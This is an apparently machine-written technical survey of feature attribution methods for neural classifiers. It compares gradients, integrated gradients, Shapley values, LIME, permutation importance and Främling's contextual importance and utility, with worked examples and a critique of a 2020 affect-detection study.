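# Interpreting feature attribution scores from neural classifiers as measures of feature importance

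## Attribution scores and the different meanings of feature importance

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. It works from features, such as the columns of a table (age, income), the pixels of an image or the words of a text. A feature attribution method gives each feature an attribution score for one prediction of the classifier. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor may see them next to a model's diagnosis as an explanation for it. Whether a high score means that the feature was important depends on what "important" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

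A neural classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_c$ into class probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.982 and 6 gives 0.998. A feature that adds 2 to the difference may therefore add 38 percentage points of probability or fewer than two, depending on where the other features have already put the prediction. So an attribution score needs a stated output, and the literature is not uniform about which one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, take the logit, while Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*,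 take the class probability. Below, $f(x)$ stands for whichever output the user has picked.

Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter globally but not for a particular prediction, or the reverse. Practitioners often build a global score by averaging the absolute values of many local scores, but averaging does not change which kind of importance the scores measure.

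### The main attribution methods

The simplest local score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly from its current value. Its best-known fault is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though the feature alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

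Gradients are also noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image a very short distance, too short for a person to see any difference, and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added to each:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

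They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input's range worked well on their images, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged this by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging the gradients with their signs kept gives exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whereas averaging their absolute values gives something that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. In the example above, small noise around $x=2$ stays on the flat part, so the average stays at practically 0.

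Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by bringing in a second input, the reference $x'$ (the literature often calls it a baseline). The method walks in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example with $x'=0$ and $x=2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½ and the score is $2 \times ½ = 1$. That equals the whole change in the output, and not by luck. IG satisfies completeness, the property that a prediction's scores add up to the output minus the output at the reference:

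$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line, the rate of change of $f$ equals the sum over features of gradient times $(x_i - x_i')$. Integrating that rate from start to finish shows that the total change in $f$ equals the sum of the scores. The 2017 paper also argued that IG is the only method of its kind under certain axioms, but completeness does not depend on that claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the claim as first stated, and uses other sets of axioms to single out IG.

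The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $N$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

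The bracketed term is the amount feature $i$ adds to the output when it joins the set $S$. The fraction is the probability that the features before $i$ in a random ordering are exactly those in $S$, so the Shapley value is the average contribution of $i$ over all orderings. Shapley values are also complete, meaning they sum to the output with every feature present minus the output with none.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so the user has to decide how to represent a missing feature. One option is to substitute its value from a fixed reference input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a version of Shapley values that uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. Computing the values exactly requires a sum over sets of features, and the number of sets doubles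 with each added feature, so most software estimates the values by sampling.

Two complete methods can still assign different scores for the same prediction, because completeness fixes only the scores' total. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) give the example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is the smaller feature, so IG gives it the whole change, with scores of 1 and 0. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders in which the features can be changed from their reference values to their input values. In each order, the output rises only when the second feature is changed, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

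LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no gradients and treats the classifier as a black box. It breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and switches off random subsets of them. It records the classifier's output for each altered copy $z$ and gives copies closer to the original a larger weight $\pi_x(z)$. Then it fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to those outputs by minimising

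$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for the parts left on and off, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights and penalty makes this regression return Shapley values. LIME's usual settings do not, and its scores need not add up to anything exact.

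### Four meanings of importance

In decision theory, a feature is important to the extent that changing it can change the outcome, compared with the other features. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) takes this definition from multi-attribute utility theory, which models a preference as a weighted sum $u = \sum_i w_i u_i(x_i)$. Each $u_i$ rates a feature's value from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights sum to 1. Moving feature $i$ from worst to best raises $u$ by $w_i$, so the weight equals the output range. This is not true of coefficients on raw features. Comparing a coefficient of 0.001 per euro with one of 0.5 per child tells us little about their importance until each is multiplied by the range of its feature. Contextual importance applies the idea of an output range to models that have no per-feature weights.

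Influence, by contrast, is how much a feature's present value raises or lowers the output compared with a reference value, so it has a sign. Shapley values and IG scores measure influence, as do LIME's coefficients when a zero stands for a deleted word or a greyed-out patch. The gradient fits neither description well. It has a sign but no reference value, and because it is a rate of change at one point, it doesn't measure how far the output could move.

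Machine-learning work on whole models usually means something else again, namely a loss of accuracy. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's column across the dataset, so that each case receives some other case's value, and measures how much worse the model gets:

$$\text{PFI}_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(\tilde X_i, X_{-i}))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y, f(X))\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer, $L$ the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), $\tilde X_i$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-i}$ all the others. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the ratio of the two losses instead of the difference and call it model reliance. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that the loss doubles. They chose this name because the ratio describes one fitted model, and another model that predicts almost equally well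 may rely on quite different features.

Finally, importance can mean statistical association between the feature and the target, which is a property of the data and requires no model. The association is marginal if the feature alone carries information about the target, and conditional if the feature adds information once all the other features are known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) shows with two small examples that neither form implies the other. In the first, two fair coins are tossed and $Y$ is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Each coin alone is useless for predicting $Y$, but the two together predict it perfectly. In the second, $Y$ equals $X_1$, and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of $X_1$. $X_2$ alone is an excellent predictor of $Y$, but it adds nothing once $X_1$ is known.

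*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) quantifies these associations. It defines marginal importance as the drop in the best achievable loss from adding a feature to a model with only a constant, and conditional importance as the drop from adding it to a model that already has all the other features. With squared error, each coin has a marginal importance of 0 and a conditional importance of 0.25, which is the entire variance of $Y$. Averaging the drop over both orders of adding the coins gives each coin a Shapley importance of 0.125. This Shapley value measures predictive power over a population, so it differs from the Shapley value of one prediction.

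Permutation importance is often used as a measure of association, but it can be positive for a feature that carries no information about the target. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, $Y$ is unrelated to both, and the model is $f = x_1 - x_2$. On the original data, the model always outputs 0, and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the match with $X_2$, so the output varies and the error rises to 3. The permutation importance of $X_1$ is therefore 2, which correctly reflects the model's use of $X_1$ but does not show that $X_1$ is associated with $Y$. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for such measures, also warns that loss-based importance is not equivalent to statistical dependence.

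Which form of association should count depends partly on the user's purpose. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) argue that every importance measure should be zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the others. They grant that beyond this minimum, the choice of measure depends on the user's aim. For example, floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of house prices. Someone looking for unique contributions will want to discount both, while someone who only wants useful predictors will not.

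Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, go further and treat the various notions of importance as answers to different scientific questions rather than estimates of a single quantity. They also work out when the notions agree on which features have no importance. If the target is an exact, well-behaved function of the features and no feature is redundant, the function does not depend on a feature precisely when that feature has no conditional association with the target. Real data with noise and overlapping features rarely meet those conditions. Their list also includes causal effect, which is how the target would change if someone changed the feature in the world. None of the scores above measures this without further assumptions.

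### A linear model

The gap between weight and influence is easiest to see in a linear model, where nothing is hidden. Let

$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Nx_N,$$

and let absent features take their average value. The output with only the set $S$ present is

$$v(S) = w_0 + \sum_{j\in S} w_jx_j + \sum_{j\notin S} w_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

Adding feature $i$ replaces $w_i\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ with $w_ix_i$ and touches nothing else. The change is the same for every $S$, so the average over all orders of arrival is that same change:

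$$\phi_i = w_i\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\bigr).$$

Lundberg and Lee state this result for independent features. They give the starting value as the constant $w_0$, but the scores sum correctly only if it is the average prediction. The two are equal only when the weighted sum of the average feature values is zero. IG gives $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, which is the Shapley value if the reference is the average input. The gradient is $w_i$.

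Främling uses the function $0.4x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 + 0.1x_4$, with every feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the input where all four features equal 0.5, every Shapley value is 0. Varying $x_1$ alone from 0 to 1 still changes the output by 0.4, so reading the scores as importance would wrongly suggest that no feature matters.

Permutation importance recovers the weights in this example when the loss is absolute error, but not when it is squared error. With absolute error, the four features get shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the same figures Främling found by experiment. With squared error, a formula that Fisher and colleagues derived for linear models reduces here to $2w_i^2\,\text{Var}(X_i)$. Because the weights are squared, the shares become about 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent, though the features stay in the same order.

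### The student's average grade

Främling illustrates the same distinction with a student's weighted average. The credits of each course are the weights, and the grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the utility. Suppose a student takes mathematics for 10 credits, statistics for 6 and writing for 4. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With grades of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90, the average is

$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.76,$$

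or 8.56 at a university that marks from 4 to 10. Credits and grades explain this result completely, and there is no influence anywhere in the calculation. It appears only when someone picks a group to compare the student with. Say the student's own year averaged 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90 in the three courses, and a second class, strong in mathematics, averaged 0.90, 0.50 and 0.80.

| Course | Weight | Grade | Influence against own year | Influence against second class |
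|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Statistics | 0.3 | 0.60 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Writing | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.76 (weighted) | +0.02 | 0 |

Both columns of influences are complete, meaning that each sums to the difference between the student's average and the baseline, which is 0.02 for the year and zero for the second class. Mathematics has a positive influence in one column and a negative influence in the other, even though its grade and credits are the same in both. Writing has no influence when the student is compared with their own year, even though it counts for a fifth of the average.

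If everyone in the year had scored 0.90 in writing, shuffling the writing grades among students would change nobody's average, so the permutation importance of writing would be 0 even though its weight would still be 0.2. A course that carries no credits would have a weight, influence and permutation importance of 0. Its grade would probably still be associated with the average, since students who do well in one course tend to do well in others.

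### The question behind each meaning

The right-hand column below gives each measure's value for a linear model that has independent features and predicts the average outcome correctly. Measures that need a loss use squared error.

| Meaning | Question | What it requires | Value in a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight or output range | How much could changing this feature change the output? | The model and the feature's permitted range | $w_i$, with features on a 0 to 1 scale |
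| Influence | How far does the present value push the output from where the reference would put it? | The model, one input and a reference | $w_i(x_i - x_i')$ |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does this model lose when the feature's values are scrambled? | The model and data with known answers | $2w_i^2\,\text{Var}(X_i)$ |
| Statistical association | Does the feature carry information about the target, alone or beyond the other features? | Data with known answers | $w_i^2\,\text{Var}(X_i)$ |

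## Contextual importance and utility: scores between 0 and 1

Unlike a linear model, which has one weight per feature, a neural network has thousands of weights, and none of them alone gives a feature's effect on the output. Importance in the decision-theoretic sense therefore has to be measured from the network's inputs and outputs. Contextual importance and utility (CIU), a method by the computer scientist Kary Främling, varies one feature of a single case while holding the others fixed, and records the range of the resulting outputs. Contextual importance (CI) is the width of that range as a share of the output's full range. Contextual utility (CU) is the position of the current output within the recorded range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

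### Origins

Främling's *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* (2020) traces the method to a planning problem in the early 1990s. The French region of Rhône-Alpes needed a disposal site for industrial waste, and experts and regional officials had drawn up 15 criteria for rating more than 3,000 candidate sites. Dozens of decision makers disagreed about how much each criterion should weigh and about utilities, such as when an effect on recreation stops being acceptable. The project compared three decision methods, and the decision makers treated the ability to explain a site's score as a core criterion for choosing a method. Främling wanted a machine-learning model to learn the preferences from existing sites, but a model that nobody could explain was unacceptable.

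Främling developed CIU to avoid this problem. It takes the weight and the utility from multi-attribute utility theory and estimates both from a model's behaviour, so it works with any kind of model. Främling first described it in a French thesis in 1992, presented it at a neural-network conference in 1995 and set it out fully in a doctoral thesis in 1996. Most researchers trying to explain neural networks at the time were extracting rules from them, and few people read about CIU. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that no paper on the method appeared between 1996 and 2019.

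Främling worked on other subjects during the gap, such as the internet of things, and returned to CIU after taking a professorship at Umeå University in 2017. The first paper after the gap was *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (2020), which Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar had presented at a workshop in 2019. It applied CIU to linear and non-linear models and computed the scores for every class, so users could also ask why the model had not chosen another class. The method is still marginal in the field. In *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides, Främling complains that dozens of surveys hardly mention it.

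Främling wrote the first version of the software in Matlab. An R package followed in 2021 and reached version 0.8 in June 2025. In Python, a complete rewrite called py-ciu replaced a basic 2020 version at the end of 2023.

### The two formulas

Take a case $x$ and a feature $i$. Let $y^{\min}_i(x)$ and $y^{\max}_i(x)$ be the lowest and highest outputs that changing feature $i$ can produce while every other feature keeps its value in $x$. Let MIN and MAX be the ends of the output's full range. Then

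$$\text{CI}_i(x) = \frac{y^{\max}_i(x) - y^{\min}_i(x)}{\text{MAX} - \text{MIN}}, \qquad \text{CU}_i(x) = \frac{f(x) - y^{\min}_i(x)}{y^{\max}_i(x) - y^{\min}_i(x)}.$$

For a class probability, MIN is 0 and MAX is 1, so CI is the difference between the highest and lowest probability. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, the software can use the lowest and highest values in the training data as MIN and MAX.

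CU is defined so that a high output is good. If the output is a price and the buyer prefers low prices, CU becomes 1 − CU and CI stays the same. The same flip occurs between the classes of a two-class classifier, because their probabilities always sum to 1. Främling's 2020 paper gives the example of a small network that separates "AND" from "not AND". At the point $(0.5, 0.1)$, the second input has a CI of 0.50 for both classes, but its CU is 0.93 for "not AND" and 0.07 for "AND".

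In a weighted sum of utilities, CI equals the weight and CU equals the utility, so for the student in the previous section, mathematics has a CI of 0.5 and a CU of 0.80. CIU only becomes useful when there are no weights to look up. One of Främling's examples is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{x_1} + x_2^2\right)$$

with both features between 0 and 1. At $(0.1, 0.2)$ the output is 0.178. Changing $x_1$ moves it between 0.02 and 0.52, and changing $x_2$ moves it between 0.158 and 0.658. Both features therefore have a CI of 0.5. Their CUs are $(0.178 - 0.02)/0.5 = 0.32$ and $(0.178 - 0.158)/0.5 = 0.04$, so the output is low mainly because $x_2$ has almost its worst possible value. The gradient at the same point is 0.79 for $x_1$ and 0.20 for $x_2$. It makes $x_1$ look four times as important because the square root happens to be steep there.

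In this example, multiplying each CI by its CU and adding the results gives back the output, $0.158 + 0.02 = 0.178$. This works because the function is a sum of separate terms, and it fails once features interact. *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022) shows the failure with exclusive or (XOR), a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At $(1, 0)$ each input has a CI of 1 and a CU of 1, so the products sum to 2 although the output is only 1. Utility theory requires additivity to rank options by a sum of separate utilities. Främling drops the requirement because CIU has to explain an output, not rank options. The word "contextual" means that a feature's importance can depend on the values of other features. For example, the outdoor temperature matters a great deal to a person standing outside and hardly at all once that person goes indoors. For comparison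 with Shapley values and LIME, the same paper combines CI and CU into a signed score, contextual influence, which measures CU from a neutral reference value.

The 2022 paper also changes the denominator of CI from the declared range, MIN to MAX, to the range the model can reach when all features change together. This makes it easy to prove that CI lies between 0 and 1, because any output reachable by changing some features is also reachable by changing all of them. In practice, the software seldom estimates that range, and for classifiers it uses 0 and 1 instead. The two ranges can give different scores. If a model's probabilities always stay between 0.2 and 0.6, and one feature can move the output across that whole interval, the feature has a CI of 0.4 with the declared range and 1 with the reachable range.

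### Finding the lowest and highest outputs

All the difficulty lies in $y^{\min}$ and $y^{\max}$, because everything else in the formulas is arithmetic. A general-purpose program cannot solve for them, so it tries many values of the feature and looks at the outputs. Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, describes how py-ciu does this:

1. Take the range of the feature from the user or, failing that, from the smallest and largest values in the training data.
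2. If the feature is categorical, make a copy of the case for each possible category.
3. If it is numerical, make one copy with the smallest value and one with the largest. For a group of features, make every combination of these end values and the categories.
4. If there are fewer copies than the user asked for (100 by default), add copies with random values from the range.
5. Add the case itself, unchanged.
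6. Run the model on all the copies and keep the lowest and the highest output.

The set has to include the case itself because the feature's current value is one of the values it can take. Including the case guarantees that $y^{\min} \le f(x) \le y^{\max}$, which keeps CU between 0 and 1. Without it, every sampled output may be lower than $f(x)$, and CU then exceeds 1.

The ends of the range matter because in many models the output rises or falls steadily with a feature, so its extremes lie exactly at the ends. Two copies, one at each end, then give the exact answer, as Främling noted in 2023. Random draws almost never hit the ends. They miss little for a straight line, where 100 uniform draws cover about 98 percent of the range on average, but they miss more where the output changes quickly near an end. For $x_1$ in the square-root example, 100 purely random draws give an average CI of about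 0.45, when the true value is 0.5. The programs of 2020 still sampled this way.

Adding the ends of the feature's range to the sample does not help find a peak in the middle. If the output is high only in one percent of that range, a hundred random draws all miss the peak about 37 percent of the time. A sample can miss part of the true output range but cannot add to it, so the sampled CI is never higher than the true CI for the chosen feature range. The sampled CU can be too high or too low, depending on which end of the output range the sample missed.

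### The affect-detection study of 2020

In *Decision Explanation*, Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2020) applied CIU to a neural network that classifies a person's mental state from body sensor data. Their main data came from WESAD, a public set of recordings from 15 people wearing sensors on the chest and wrist. They used one participant's eight chest signals, reduced to 10 readings per second, which gave 29,350 rows. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and four output classes: baseline, stress, amusement and meditation.

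The network gave a 97 percent probability of meditation for the reading that Fouladgar and colleagues set out to explain. For each signal, they drew 100 values uniformly between its minimum and maximum in the training data, kept the other seven signals fixed, and recorded the lowest and highest probability of meditation. The samples did not include the reading itself, and could include the ends of the range only by chance.

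| Signal | Reading | Lowest output | Highest output | CI | CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC0 (acceleration, first axis) | 0.898 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 7% | 54% |
| ACC1 (second axis) | −0.003 | 0.0 | 0.969 | 97% | 100% |
| ACC2 (third axis) | −0.179 | 0.0 | 0.959 | 96% | 100% |
| ECG (heart) | −0.003 | 0.965 | 0.972 | 0.63% | 53% |
| EDA (skin conductance) | 7.078 | 0.0 | 0.999 | 100% | 97% |
| EMG (muscle activity) | 0.001 | 0.845 | 0.969 | 12% | 100% |
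| TEMP (skin temperature) | 32.97 | 0.0 | 0.732 | 73% | 100% |
| RESP (breathing) | −0.865 | 0.0 | 0.991 | 99% | 98% |

Fouladgar and colleagues concluded that ACC1, ACC2, EDA and RESP were highly important, and that the other signals, except temperature, could be ignored. They found this plausible because the meditation sessions were meant to calm participants after the exciting ones, which should show in skin conductance and breathing. Participants also sat while meditating, but could sit or stand in the baseline state.

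The eight CI values add up to about 485 percent, so they are not shares of a total. Any one of five signals can bring the probability of meditation down to 0 on its own, and each of the five is credited with nearly the whole drop. Dividing by 485 would give skin conductance "a fifth of the importance", a figure with no basis in the definition of CI. In 2020 Främling left open whether normalising the values might sometimes be better.

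Readers also need the CI column to interpret the CU column. The heart signal's CU of 53 percent places the reading near the middle of its interval, but that interval is less than one percentage point wide, so the reading's position in it makes no practical difference to the prediction.

The figures for temperature cannot all be right, because the highest output in the sample was 0.732 but the network's output at the actual temperature was 0.97. With these values, the formula for CU gives about 1.3, which is above the maximum of 1. Presumably the network assigns a high probability to meditation only within a narrow band of temperatures, and none of the 100 draws fell inside it. Fouladgar and colleagues noticed the problem, which also slightly affects ACC2, and treated the actual output as equal to the sampled maximum. This capped CU at 100 percent but left CI at 73 percent. Since the output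 can be 0 at some temperatures and is 0.97 at the present one, the true CI is at least 97 percent, which changes temperature's rating on the study's verbal scale from "rather important" to "highly important". Adding the unchanged case to the sample, as the later packages do, would have corrected both scores with one extra run of the model.

Verbal scales are themselves a weak point because each program or study sets its own thresholds. In the 2020 study, any CI between 25 and 50 percent counted as "important". In the py-ciu paper's example of an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, the software labels a CI of 0.27 for the passenger's sex "low importance".

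The second experiment used MAHNOB-HCI, a dataset of physiological recordings made while people watched film clips. The setup was the same, with seven signals from one participant and three emotions. The network gave "surprised" a probability of 100 percent.

| Signal | Lowest output | Highest output | CI | CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ECG2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
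| ECG3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| GSR1 (skin response) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| GSR2 (skin response) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| RESP | 0.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| TEMP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

For the five signals with a CI of 0, the lowest and highest outputs are equal, at least to the printed precision. CU is then $(1-1)/(1-1)$, or 0/0, which is undefined. The table shows 0%, which a reader who knows the definition will take to mean that the signal had its least favourable possible reading. But every reading of these signals left "surprised" at 100%, so a CU of 100% would be just as reasonable. Främling's 2022 paper marks such cases as undefined, and any program that reports CU should do the same.

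### The choice of range and unrealistic inputs

CI depends on how far the user lets the feature vary. Suppose a credit model gives an approval score of 0.1 at an income of 20,000 euros and adds 0.01 for every further 1,000 euros. If incomes in the training data range from 20,000 to 60,000 euros, income has a CI of 0.40, and an applicant who earns 50,000 has a CU of 0.75. If one person with an income of 100,000 is added to the data and the model stays the same, CI doubles to 0.80 and the applicant's CU falls to 0.38. A faulty sensor reading can have the same effect, because the minimum and maximum of a dataset are especially sensitive to outliers. A very wide range also spreads the random draws into regions that contain almost no real cases.

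Främling (2020) recommends the minimum and maximum of the training data as the safest range, because many models behave unpredictably beyond them, but acknowledges that the valid range may differ from case to case. The R package documented in *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2025) lets users set limits for all cases or for a single one, so they can exclude outliers or restrict a feature to changes that are possible for the person concerned. Two CI values are comparable only if their ranges are comparable, so the range needs to be reported with the score.

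Even when each feature's range is sensible, the combinations of values may not be. In the WESAD study, ACC0, ACC1 and ACC2 are the three axes of one accelerometer. In a person at rest, they mostly register gravity, so a change of posture normally changes at least two of them together. The samples for ACC1 varied that axis and held the other two fixed, so many of them must contain readings that no resting body could produce. The training data included nothing like them. The CI of 97 percent for ACC1 may come largely from the network's outputs for such inputs.

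Främling has replied to this objection in several papers, beginning with *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020). Främling regards unrealistic samples as harmless for models whose outputs stay within their proper limits even on unfamiliar inputs. Such models include random forests and the type of network in Främling's thesis. For other models, the user could discard samples that lie too far from the training data, but Främling has left the details to future research. The papers also correctly note that LIME and the sampling versions of Shapley values have the same problem, but this does not solve it.

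The argument about limits is too weak for classifiers, because a softmax output always lies between 0 and 1, so every softmax classifier meets this standard. A probability of 0.999 for an impossible posture is within the limits but meaningless as a statement about people. Främling can fairly answer that CI describes the model, and the model does produce that output. But someone who wants to know which signals matter among readings that can occur needs the filtered version.

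Främling also proposes using the weakness to test the model. When all features vary together, CI should be 1 by definition. *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* reports values of 0.82 for setosa, 1.10 for versicolor and 1.11 for virginica, from a network that sorts iris flowers into these three species using four measurements. A value above 1 means that the network's outputs went below 0 or above 1 somewhere. A value below 1 can mean that the 1,000 random samples missed the extremes, or that the training data covers some region poorly. Främling suggests adding artificial training examples to correct such errors. A softmax classifier, however, can never score above 1 on this test, because its outputs always stay between 0 and 1.

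### Redundant features and joint importance

Even perfect sampling over realistic inputs leaves one problem, which comes from changing features one at a time. The logical function OR is 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Its CI values, with the inputs first taken singly and then together, are:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | CI of $x_1$ | CI of $x_2$ | Joint CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
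| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $(1, 1)$, setting either input to 0 changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1. Each input therefore has a CI of 0 and an undefined CU. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the output depends on neither input, even though it is determined entirely by the two. Setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0, so their joint CI and joint CU are both 1.

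The zeros in the MAHNOB-HCI table are open to the same doubt. The network may ignore ECG1 and ECG3, or it may use them as substitutes for each other, so that "surprised" stays at 100 percent as long as one of them keeps its present value. Fouladgar and colleagues favoured the first reading and pointed out that the three emotions overlap on all five of these signals. But that overlap describes each signal separately, and nobody tested combinations by varying the signals in pairs. ECG2 and RESP show the opposite pattern, since changing either one is enough to bring the probability down to 0. Two inputs joined by AND behave like this at $(1, 1)$, where each has a CI of 1.

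The formulas for CI and CU apply unchanged to a group of features, with the lowest and highest outputs taken over all changes to the whole group. A group's CI is at least as large as the largest CI among its members, because changing one member and leaving the rest alone is one way of changing the group. How the group's CI compares with the sum of its members' CIs depends on the model. The two are equal for a weighted sum. For OR at $(1, 1)$, the group's CI is 1 and the sum is 0, while for XOR the group's CI is also 1 but the sum is 2.

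For a flower that the iris network classified as virginica, Främling reports a CI of 0.638 for petal length, 0.448 for petal width, and 0.903 for the two together. *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* analyses a flower with identical measurements, using a network of the same type that also clearly favours virginica. In that network, petal width has a CI of only 0.287, while the joint CI of petal length and width is 0.921. The joint CI differed much less between the two networks than the CI of petal width alone.

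Främling calls a named group an intermediate concept. The idea comes from the waste-site project, where criteria were grouped under headings such as hydrology and access to explain a site's score in broader terms. Groups can contain smaller groups, and the program can then compute a member's CI relative to its group by dividing by the group's output range. Petal length covers $0.638/0.903$, or 71 percent, of the output range that the petal features can cover together, and petal width covers 50 percent.

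Such grouping helps most when a dataset has many correlated features. The py-ciu paper uses a model that predicts the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, from 80 features. Many of these are strongly correlated, so a single feature often has a small CI even when several related features together have a large one. Främling groups the features under headings such as "Garage", "Basement" and "House condition". A user can start with an explanation in terms of these groups and then look at the individual features in one of them.

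Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, leave the choice of groups to a domain expert and say that there is no fixed rule for it. In their car insurance example, an expert might sort the features into customer profile, customer history and vehicle. Främling prefers to group features to suit the reader of the explanation rather than by their statistical dependencies. This makes explanations easier to read, but grouping then becomes a weaker remedy for redundancy. If the model can infer the same thing from a feature in "Garage" and another in "House condition", both groups may get a CI near 0. And when a user opens a group that contains two redundant features, the CI of each relative to the group is 0, as it is for OR.

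Larger groups are also harder to sample. Ten numerical features have 1,024 combinations of end values, far more than the default of 100 samples, and Främling's own code uses 1,000 samples for "House condition". Testing every group is infeasible with 80 features, which form more than $10^{24}$ groups. Testing every pair is feasible, since there are only 3,160. This would reveal two features that can substitute for each other but would miss a set of three. For example, for an OR of three inputs at $(1, 1, 1)$, every pair has a joint CI of 0.

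## What a bounded range does and does not tell the reader

Contextual importance (CI) and many other scores stay between 0 and 1, but sharing a range does not make them comparable. A score of 0.5 may stand for half of the output's range, half of the credit for a prediction, or a weight that training has not yet moved from its starting value. Readers need to know what keeps a score inside the range to interpret it. The common bounds come from the score's definition, a probability output, division by the other scores, a learned weight, or a count of logical explanations.

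| Source of the bound | Formula | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (CI) | $\dfrac{y^{\max}_i-y^{\min}_i}{\text{MAX}-\text{MIN}}$ | Changing this feature alone never changes the output | Changing this feature alone can move the output across its full range |
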